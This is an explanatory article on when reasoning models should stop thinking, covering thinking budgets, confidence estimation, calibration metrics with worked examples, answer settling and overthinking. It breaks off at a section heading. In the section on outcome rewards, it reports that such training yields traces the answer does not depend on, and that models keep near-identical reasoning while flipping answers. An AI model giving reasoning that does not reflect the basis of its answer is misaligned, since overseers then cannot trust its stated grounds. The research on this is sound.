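# When reasoning models should stop thinking, and what extra thinking does to their confidence

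## Reasoning traces, confidence and calibration

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, two early examples, is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train these models to try an approach, check it, and go back when it fails, and the extra work raises accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. It also takes time and money, because the model generates the steps one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Stopping too early can lose an answer the model was about to reach, but continuing too long wastes time and money on tokens that change nothing. Extra reasoning also affects the model's confidence in its answer, which may come to match its accuracy more closely or may simply rise.

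### How a trace begins and ends

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. It usually starts with a special marker and ends with an end-of-thinking marker, as Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*.

By default, the model ends its reasoning trace by producing an end-of-thinking marker. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the marker, and the software picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn according to those probabilities. The trace ends when the software picks the marker. The model therefore learns its default stopping behavior in training. A token limit can also cut generation off, sometimes in the middle of a reasoning step.

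Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can insert the marker themselves. Yoon and colleagues insert it at successive points in a trace, followed by the word "Answer:", and the model then gives its answer and its confidence at that point. Some stopping rules use these provisional answers as a signal (see "Stopping signals in the written output"). The marker can also be inserted before any reasoning begins. Qwen3, which has a thinking and a non-thinking mode, skips its reasoning when the software puts an empty trace in front of the response.

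Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. The two basic ways to increase it are to lengthen the trace or to ask the model the same question several times and combine the answers, usually by majority vote. Random token choice makes these samples differ. A longer trace builds on everything already in it, so the model can correct an early mistake or keep reasoning from it. Separate samples each start from scratch, but they share the model's systematic errors.

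### Effort levels and thinking budgets

Users of commercial models choose a thinking setting, which by late 2026 is usually a named level of effort. They rarely manipulate the end-of-thinking marker directly.

OpenAI offers seven levels of reasoning effort: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company recommends for most reasoning work, does not support "none". Within a level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. A "pro" mode puts more model work into a request at any effort level. Users can also cap the total number of generated tokens, including reasoning. A response that hits this cap is returned as incomplete and may contain no visible answer, but the user still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

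Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five effort levels for Claude, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate parameter sets a strict limit on the trace and answer combined. At low or medium effort, the model may skip the trace on simple requests, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. Older Claude models took a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that this budget was a target and the model could use fewer tokens. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later reject a thinking budget.

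Google made a similar change. Google Cloud's *Thinking* page gives token budgets for the Gemini 2.5 models, up to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and describes them as soft limits. Gemini 3 and later models take a thinking level instead. For Gemini 4 Argon, the levels are low, medium and high, and the default is medium.

A static budget, which sets the same token limit for every question, is the simplest stopping rule. An effort level is looser because it changes how inclined the model is to keep thinking but leaves the exact stopping point to the model. Anthropic's *Thinking* page states that users see at most a summary of the trace. OpenAI's interface does not return the raw reasoning either. Rules that monitor a trace as it grows are therefore mostly for developers and people who run open models.

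### Where a confidence number comes from

In this field, confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for estimating it into white-box methods, which need the model's internal outputs, and black-box methods, which need only its text.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, as a number or a phrase, along with its answer. Researchers call the result stated or verbalized confidence. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, offer ten bins that run from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". This method takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number depends on the wording of the request.

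Token probability requires more access to the model. The model has already computed a probability for each token of its answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers correct for length, for example by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.87 here. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such variants, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

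It is also possible to combine token probability with stated confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model expresses its confidence as a digit $d$ from 0 to 9, and the method averages over all the digits it might have written:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.4, its confidence is $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.75=0.87$.

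Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to the model's internals. The researcher draws, say, ten answers, groups the equivalent ones, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence in that group's answer. One drawback is that this takes ten full generations. A more serious one, raised in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that consistent answers can be wrong. A model with a firm misconception will repeat it in every sample. One response is to look for agreement across different models, since they often make different mistakes.

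Finally, a hidden-state probe reads the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. In its simplest form the probe is a linear classifier,

$$c=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at some chosen token, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are weights that the researcher fits on answers already marked right or wrong. A probe is cheap to run and can pick up information that never reaches the text. It needs labelled data and open access to the model, however, and researchers have to fit it again when the model changes.

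### Measuring confidence against correctness

Take $n$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(y=1\mid c=p)=p$$

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Both definitions apply however long the model reasons, and more reasoning can change both properties (see "What more reasoning does to calibration").

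Here are ten invented answers, half of them correct.

| Answer | Confidence $c_i$ | Correct? | Squared error $(c_i-y_i)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

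$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

Mean confidence in the table is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is +0.20. A negative gap would mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks more closely. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually of equal width, compares mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$, and averages the absolute differences in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

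$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With five equal bins, the three confidence values in the table fall into three different bins. At 0.9 the accuracy is 0.75, at 0.7 it is 0.25 and at 0.3 it is 0.50. The sum is

$$0.4\times0.15+0.4\times0.45+0.2\times0.20=0.06+0.18+0.04=0.28$$

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that ECE discards the direction of each error. Here the model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.7 but underconfident at 0.3, and the ECE of 0.28 does not show this.

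ECE can never be smaller than the absolute overconfidence gap. To see why, split the gap by bin:

$$G=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

This is the ECE formula without the absolute value signs. In the example, the terms are +0.06, +0.18 and −0.04, which add up to 0.20. Terms of opposite sign cancel in the gap but not in ECE, so $|G|\le\mathrm{ECE}$ by the triangle inequality. The two are equal when all nonzero terms have the same sign. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses such a case in a proof, where ECE reduces to the "over-confidence gap". The two are also always equal when there is only one bin, so coarse bins can hide calibration error.

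Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved the bound for the underlying probabilities, without bins. They start from the average confidence on wrong answers and the average doubt (one minus confidence) on correct answers, which are 0.66 and 0.26 in the table. Half the answers are wrong and half are correct, so weighting each average by its share and subtracting gives $0.5\times0.66-0.5\times0.26=0.20$, which is the overconfidence gap.

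The Brier score needs no bins at all. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.98, so the score is 0.298. Lower is better. Because every bin holds a single confidence value, the score splits exactly into two parts. The average squared calibration error of the bins, weighted by bin size, contributes 0.098. The other 0.200 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers inside each bin, and only a confidence signal that separates them better could reduce it.

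Some of that mixture may come from chance. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability that one particular answer is correct from the probability that the model answers the question correctly on a new attempt. They call agreement with the second probability *capability calibration*. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of samples and always reports 0.7. Its confidence has zero squared error as an estimate of its ability on that question, but the expected Brier score against single answers is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$, the variance of correctness across samples. The usual scores and the ten-answer example concern single answers.

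AUROC measures discrimination alone. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the value is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

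The five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer does in 5, and the other 7 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is $(13+3.5)/25=0.66$. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. The curve in the name comes from moving the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. A threshold of 0.9 accepts three correct answers and one wrong one, while a threshold of 0.7 accepts four of each.

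Changing the confidences while leaving the ten answers alone shows how far these measures can come apart.

| Confidence assigned to the ten answers | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.298 | 0.66 |
| Each value lowered by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| The accuracy of each answer's bin | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.74 |

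Lowering every value by the same amount removes the gap but leaves plenty of calibration error, and it cannot change the ranking. Assigning 0.5 to every answer gives a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original confidences, but it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wenger and colleagues use the same example to argue that calibration alone is not enough. The last row does best, but its results are optimistic because its accuracies come from the same answers it is scored on.

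Uniform overconfidence is a fairly mild problem for a rule that stops reasoning once confidence passes a threshold, because tuning the threshold on labelled data can correct for it. It is worse if confidence ranks answers poorly, because then no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

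## Reaching an answer and having grounds for it

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave a short word problem to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The ratio has 18 parts of 9 years each, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The model wrote a reasoning trace of 1,060 tokens. The researchers ended copies of the trace at seven points and asked for a provisional answer each time.

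| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model could give the correct answer after 512 tokens, and Dong and colleagues describe the second half of the trace as confirmation. Stopping there would have returned the same answer with about half the tokens.

But an observer without the answer key had little reason to stop at token 512, when 109 had come up only once, just like 119 at token 384 and 112 at token 256. The only answer that had come up twice in a row was 99, Allen's present age. A rule that accepts two matching answers would have stopped at token 128 and returned 99. At token 768, 109 had only as much agreement as 99 had at token 128, and it didn't have more until token 1,024.

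The observer could also read the trace. If the first 512 tokens contain the division by 18, the multiplication by 11 and the addition of 10, anyone can check those three steps, and the grounds for 109 are already complete. An observer who sees only the provisional answers can't tell this. Warrant, meaning the grounds that make it reasonable to rely on an answer, can therefore come with the answer or after it, depending on what the trace contains and who is reading it.

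### Justification in philosophy

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what a true belief needs to count as knowledge. *Epistemic Justification*, a chapter of an open textbook from Rebus Community, introduces "justification" as the standard name for this additional requirement.

A person can have good reasons for a belief without believing it for those reasons. Suppose a treasurer has bank statements in a drawer which show that the accounts balance, but never opens the drawer and believes the accounts balance because of wishful thinking. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the treasurer has propositional justification, because the evidence supports the belief, but lacks doxastic justification, because the belief isn't based on that evidence.

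The treasurer lacks what philosophers call the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. The entry also describes causal theories, which require the reason to cause the belief in an appropriate way. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional alternative, in which the belief is based on the reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief after losing the reason.

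These distinctions are useful even if language models have no beliefs. If we substitute the answer for the belief and the trace for the reasons, we can ask whether the trace contains good reasons for the answer and whether the answer depends on them. The dispositional account suggests testing for dependence by deleting part of the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* covers a long dispute about whether justification depends only on conditions inside the thinker. Externalists say it does not, and hold that a suitable relation between belief and world, such as reliability, can be enough. People who rely on a model's answer can have grounds of either sort. A derivation they can follow gives them reasons. A record of 95% correct answers on similar questions gives them reliability,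 even if they don't read the trace. Calibration and the guarantees in "Stopping rules with a bound on errors" provide statistical grounds, which apply to a class of answers and do not explain why any one of them is right.

### Four events in a trace

Four different things can happen to an answer while a model reasons:

- It appears: a provisional answer takes this value for the first time.
- It settles: no later provisional answer differs from it.
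- It is correct: it matches the answer key.
- It has been checked: the trace contains a step that could have exposed an error in it.

None of these guarantees the next. In the ages example, 112 and 119 appeared and were gone by the next measurement.

A model can settle on a wrong answer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut traces short in a similar way with R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the most common result was that the answer had settled almost before the reasoning began. With full reasoning, the model still got only 35% of these questions right. Every answer has settled by the end of its trace, so about two thirds of them settled on something wrong.

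A model may reach a correct answer without checking it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 answer problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, without any written reasoning. It got 25% of them right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so luck cannot explain this result, but the trace was empty and so contained no check of the answers.

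An answer can still be wrong after a model has checked it. Liu and Wang give an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree. Each year it costs $3 to look after and grows 7 lemons, which sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money on the tree. The yearly profit is $7.50, and 90 divided by 7.5 is 12. The model wrote that it would double-check its calculations, found that they seemed correct, and answered 12. But after 12 years Carlos has only got his $90 back, and on the natural reading he starts earning in year 13. The check covered the arithmetic, which was right, but not the step from the arithmetic to the question, where the mistake was. Liu and Wang present this trace as an example of redundant reasoning, and the check was redundant, but the answer still needed checking.

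While the model is still reasoning, an observer can see that an answer has appeared and can look for text where the model checks it. The observer can't know until the end whether the answer has settled, and needs the answer key to tell whether it is correct. Stopping rules have to predict these things from the signals available during reasoning. For example, TERMINATOR predicts where the final answer first appears (see "Stopping signals inside the network"), and DEER uses the model's confidence in its provisional answers (see "Stopping signals in the written output").

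### Recalled facts and calculations

What counts as a check depends on how the model got its answer. In lectures reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the example of 13 × 25. The calculation both produces the answer, 325, and justifies it. Anyone who doubts the answer can instead multiply 13 by 100 to get 1,300, then divide by 4, which also gives 325. If the first calculation contained a mistake, the second would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

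A recalled fact has no steps to check. If a model writes that a treaty dates from 1648, then rereads the sentence and agrees with it, the agreement comes from the same stored association as the date. The model would probably agree even if the date were wrong. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* notes that Wittgenstein rejected an appeal to memory to tell what is right from what seems right. He compared it to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports were true. He was arguing against the idea of a language that only one person could understand, but the comparison also fits a model that rereads its own answer to check it.

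A model can sometimes check a recalled fact against related ones. Remembering who signed the treaty and when they died, for example, may expose a contradiction. Different ways of doing a calculation can also share an error if they all start from the same misreading of the question. Still, extra reasoning gives a model more ways to check a calculation than a recalled fact. When Liu and Wang stopped five models as soon as several provisional answers in a row agreed, accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose for all five, by 0.8 to 4 percentage points, and the models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens.

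### How early answers settle

To measure when an answer settles, Liu and Wang split each trace into sentences, ended the reasoning after each one, and recorded the model's provisional answer. The answer convergence ratio is the share of the trace needed to reach the point after which the answer no longer changes. If the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences, the ratio is 0.7. In the ages example, the ratio is between 0.36 and 0.48, measured in tokens instead of sentences.

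According to the abstract of Liu and Wang's preprint, models typically converge after 60% of the reasoning steps on mathematical tasks. Dong and colleagues repeat this figure, but it is not in the abstract of the published version. The preprint's distributions of convergence points peak near 0 for NaturalQuestions, around 0.8 for GSM8K and for MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), and near 0.9 for AIME 2024 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 60% figure may still be correct, since a distribution that peaks at 0.8 can have a lower average. But on the hardest questions, stopping at convergence would usually save much less than 40% of the trace.

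Even that saving is only visible in hindsight. Liu and Wang try to detect settling as it happens by stopping after several matching answers, but this fails badly on hard problems. With R1-Qwen-32B, accuracy fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 89.4% to 87.6% on GSM8K. Provisional answers on hard problems evidently often agree for several sentences and then change. One likely reason is that the early sentences only restate the problem or set up notation, so they don't lead the model to revise its initial guess.

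Liu and Wang also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations. It kept 90% accuracy on MATH-500 and used 17% fewer tokens. Its training labels mark the point where each answer settled, regardless of whether it was correct, so even a perfect version would stop just as readily when the settled answer was wrong.

### What later checking changes

After a model produces an answer, further reasoning can confirm it, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted how often each happens. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of 426 marked candidates and judged 94% of them to be correctly extracted.

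Over 90% of the steps from one candidate answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Oddly, the models wrote more of this text on easier problems.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also examines checks on intermediate results. It separates rechecks, which go over something the model has already derived, from rethinks, which change the approach. Rechecks made up 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps, and about 85% to 95% of these rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

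These percentages depend on who does the labelling. Long and colleagues used GPT-5. For *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people labelled 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's traces on school mathematics, with separate categories for "Verify" and "Implement" (carrying out a planned step). GPT-4.1 labelled about 28% of the test sentences as verification, while the human annotators labelled about 20%. Its mistakes were mostly on sentences of analysis or calculation. A different model with different instructions may do better, but automatic labels could well overstate how much checking reasoning models do.

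A check that confirms an answer is not necessarily a waste. Let $a$ be the probability that the answer is correct before the check, and $d$ the probability that the check catches a wrong answer. If the check never rejects a correct answer, then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confirmed})=\frac{a}{a+(1-a)(1-d)}$$

Suppose $a=0.95$. A check with $d=0.9$ confirms 95.5% of answers and cuts the chance of error among them from 5% to about 0.5%. A check with $d=0.05$ confirms 99.75% of answers and leaves the chance of error at 4.8%, so only the first check adds much warrant. Checking can therefore be useful even when it confirms most answers. The confirmation rate is less informative than $d$, which measures how often the check catches a wrong answer.

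Kang and colleagues provide some evidence on this from two small models they fine-tuned on reasoning traces. When the current candidate was wrong, the next one was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, and adding more examples of successful repair to the training data did not help. The models must detect errors somewhat more often than this, because a model can detect an error and replace it with another wrong answer. But if the detection rate is anywhere near these figures, such a model's confirmation of an answer is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

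Reflection after a first answer can still matter even if it rarely corrects a mistake. Kang and colleagues trained a detector that ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and on AIME 2025 it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. A trace can contain many reflections, so a small chance of correction at each one can add up. Some of the loss may also come from the detector mistaking other lines for answers. Long and colleagues suppressed only the rechecks that resembled earlier useless ones, which saved up to 20.3% of tokens and left accuracy about unchanged.

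### Correct answers that models abandon

Further reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many different values one can get from 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 by inserting parentheses. It worked out the four possible values, 144, 126, 122 and 121. Then it wrote "Wait", turned to checking all 14 arrangements and answered 14. There are 14 ways to place the parentheses, but many of them give the same value, so 14 doesn't answer the question asked.

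To measure the effect of such cases, Song and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking marker at each sentence boundary in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces and used the answer key to pick the best stopping point. Stopping there raised accuracy by 8% and cut thinking tokens by 72% on average across mathematics and tool-use tasks. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it recovered 61% of the failures.

Caldarella and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they stopped each trace at its first correct provisional answer. Their results on text-only questions, in percent correct, were:

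| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stop at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of all questions on which the model reached a correct answer but finished with a wrong one. For Qwen3 it is 22.1% on GPQA and about a third on AIME 2025. Caldarella and colleagues call this behavior *harmful overthinking*, as opposed to *verbose overthinking*, where the model continues reasoning after a correct answer and keeps it.

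These gaps overstate the accuracy that a better stopping rule could gain, because the answer key is used to pick the correct answer from dozens or hundreds of attempts, some of which are guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so ten independent random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time, and the average Qwen3 trace on GPQA has about 125 steps. Provisional answers are far from independent, but a model that wavers between options will often pass through the right one without having any grounds for it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random wavering should affect multiple-choice questions most, whereas in their experiments with images harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved samples against 11%). The AIME results also support them, since a correct three-digit number is rarely a lucky guess, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Some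 of the abandoned answers must have been real solutions, but it is unclear how many.

Models can lose a correct answer through a mistake later in their reasoning. One model counted 6 bricks in a picture, then claimed that two were missing on one side and changed its answer to 5. Another had an angle of 65° and later derived 61° from the plainly false equation $2x=23°$. A third correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. An AI judge sorted 4,842 such traces from tasks with images and attributed most of the lost answers to misread images or faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark.

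Rules that work without the answer key recover little of this. ThinkBrake itself compares the end-of-thinking marker with $y^\star$, the most likely other token, at each sentence boundary, and stops when

$$\log\frac{P(y^\star)}{P(\text{marker})}\le\tau$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the setting for the Qwen3 models, the marker must be at least 90% as probable as the most likely alternative. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's thinking tokens by 27.6% but lowered its average accuracy from 83.0% to 78.0%. The 14B and 32B models used 15.8% and 8.2% fewer thinking tokens, respectively, with almost no change in accuracy.

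In the image experiments of Caldarella and colleagues, stopping on agreement made models lose correct answers more often. They lost a correct answer on 10.1% of questions with full reasoning and on 18.4% when they stopped after five matching answers. This can happen when a trace reaches the right answer, then stays on a wrong one for a while before recovering. The agreement rule stops the trace while it is still on the wrong answer.

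Models do not reliably detect that they have finished. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists failure to recognise a correct answer as a main pattern of overthinking, and cites cases where models were given a correct answer in advance but discarded it and went back to reasoning.

### Whether rewarding correct answers produces supporting reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the text before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this training also produces good reasoning. They used 40 puzzle-like tasks and two measures that closely match the philosophical distinction above.

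*Causal importance of reasoning* asks whether the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token $k$ and record $p_k$, the probability that the model then gives its eventual answer. They compare it with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\bigl(p_k\,\|\,p_T\bigr)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, each distribution is over giving and not giving that answer. The score is a numerical version of Bondy's dispositional test. If the model's answer was already fixed before it began to write, every $p_k$ is close to $p_T$ and the score is near zero.

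*Sufficiency of reasoning* measures whether the trace supports the answer for someone else. The researchers delete explicit statements of the answer and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, because a trace can pass with steps missing.

Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on correct answers alone lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning apparently contributed nothing to the gain. Both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably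 because the model could not solve these tasks without working them out. In one of them, a geometry task, the traces came to include line equations and the final intersection.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a finished model gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed. Reasoning that fits two opposite answers almost equally well gives little support to either. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did.

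Yu and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models may behave differently. Causal importance can also miss evidence that an answer is right. A passage that redoes a calculation by another method and gets the same result barely changes $p_k$, so it adds almost nothing to the score, yet it may be the best evidence in the trace for the answer. Low causal importance shows that the model did not need the text to reach its answer. Sufficiency comes closer to measuring whether the text gives a reader grounds for the answer.

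A small amount of supervised training on good traces before the reinforcement learning substantially raised both properties. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them substantially. This method needed no expert traces and matched the accuracy of training on correct answers alone.

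## The choice to continue, commit or decline

At each point in a trace, a model can continue reasoning, commit to its current answer, or decline to answer. The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the grounds for an answer need to be. Whether to look for stronger grounds depends on how much time and compute more reasoning would take. Declining can mean replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person or a more capable model. It is also the right response to a question that has no answer (see "What more reasoning does to calibration"). Many benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for no answer, so guessing can never lower a score.

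### When to commit

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and declining earns 0. If the current answer has probability $p$ of being correct, committing to it earns on average

$$p-c(1-p)$$

Committing beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0 if mistakes carry no penalty, 0.5 at $c=1$, 0.9 at $c=9$ and about 0.95 at $c=20$. Equivalently, the model should commit if the odds, $p/(1-p)$, exceed $c$.

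Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose using the formula in reverse. A benchmark would state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. (One of their examples pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They call it *behavioral calibration* when a model answers only if its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. A model can do this without reporting a number, but it may be hard to train. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues developed a training method with thresholds in the prompt and reported that it failed to produce different behavior at different thresholds.

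The formula requires the actual probability of being correct, which may differ from the model's confidence. If a model reports 0.96 confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time, it will clear the threshold at $c=20$ and commit, losing an average of $20\times0.2-0.8=3.2$ points per answer.

### Wald's test and repeated checks

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. An inspector examines one item at a time and stops as soon as the evidence favors one of two hypotheses strongly enough. For a reasoning model, the hypotheses are that the current answer is right and that it is wrong, and the evidence comes from the results of checks.

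Suppose an answer has a prior probability of 0.6 of being right, and a check passes with probability 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. The odds that the answer is right start at $0.6/0.4=1.5$. By Bayes' rule, every pass multiplies them by $0.9/0.4=2.25$, and every failure multiplies them by $0.1/0.6$, or one sixth.

| Passes in a row | Odds, independent checks | Probability, independent checks | Probability if later checks repeat the first |
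|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 38.4 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

If a wrong answer loses 20 points, the odds that the answer is right must exceed 20 to 1. Three independent passes fall just short of that, and four are enough. One failure would more than cancel two passes.

Wald's test has two boundaries. The model commits above the upper one, gives up on the answer below the lower one, and continues in between. Wald's version leaves out the prior, but this only rescales the boundaries. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when the observations are independent, no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer of them on average. "Stopping rules with a bound on errors" covers methods that don't need to know the probabilities in advance.

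Independence here means that once we know whether the answer is right, the result of one check gives no further information about the next. The last column of the table shows what happens if the last three checks repeat the first. Once the first check passes, the others are certain to pass whether the answer is right or wrong, so each multiplies the odds by 1. An observer who treated all four passes as independent would be 97% confident in answers that are right 77% of the time. At $c=20$, committing to these answers would lose an average of 3.8 points each.

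Real checks often fall between entirely new checks and exact copies. If each later check has an even chance of copying the first and is otherwise new, four passes give a probability of 0.89. Redoing a calculation by a different method is close to a new check, and rereading the same lines is close to a copy. The number of checks in a trace is therefore a poor estimate of warrant unless we know how many of their errors the checks share.

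### When another step is worth its cost

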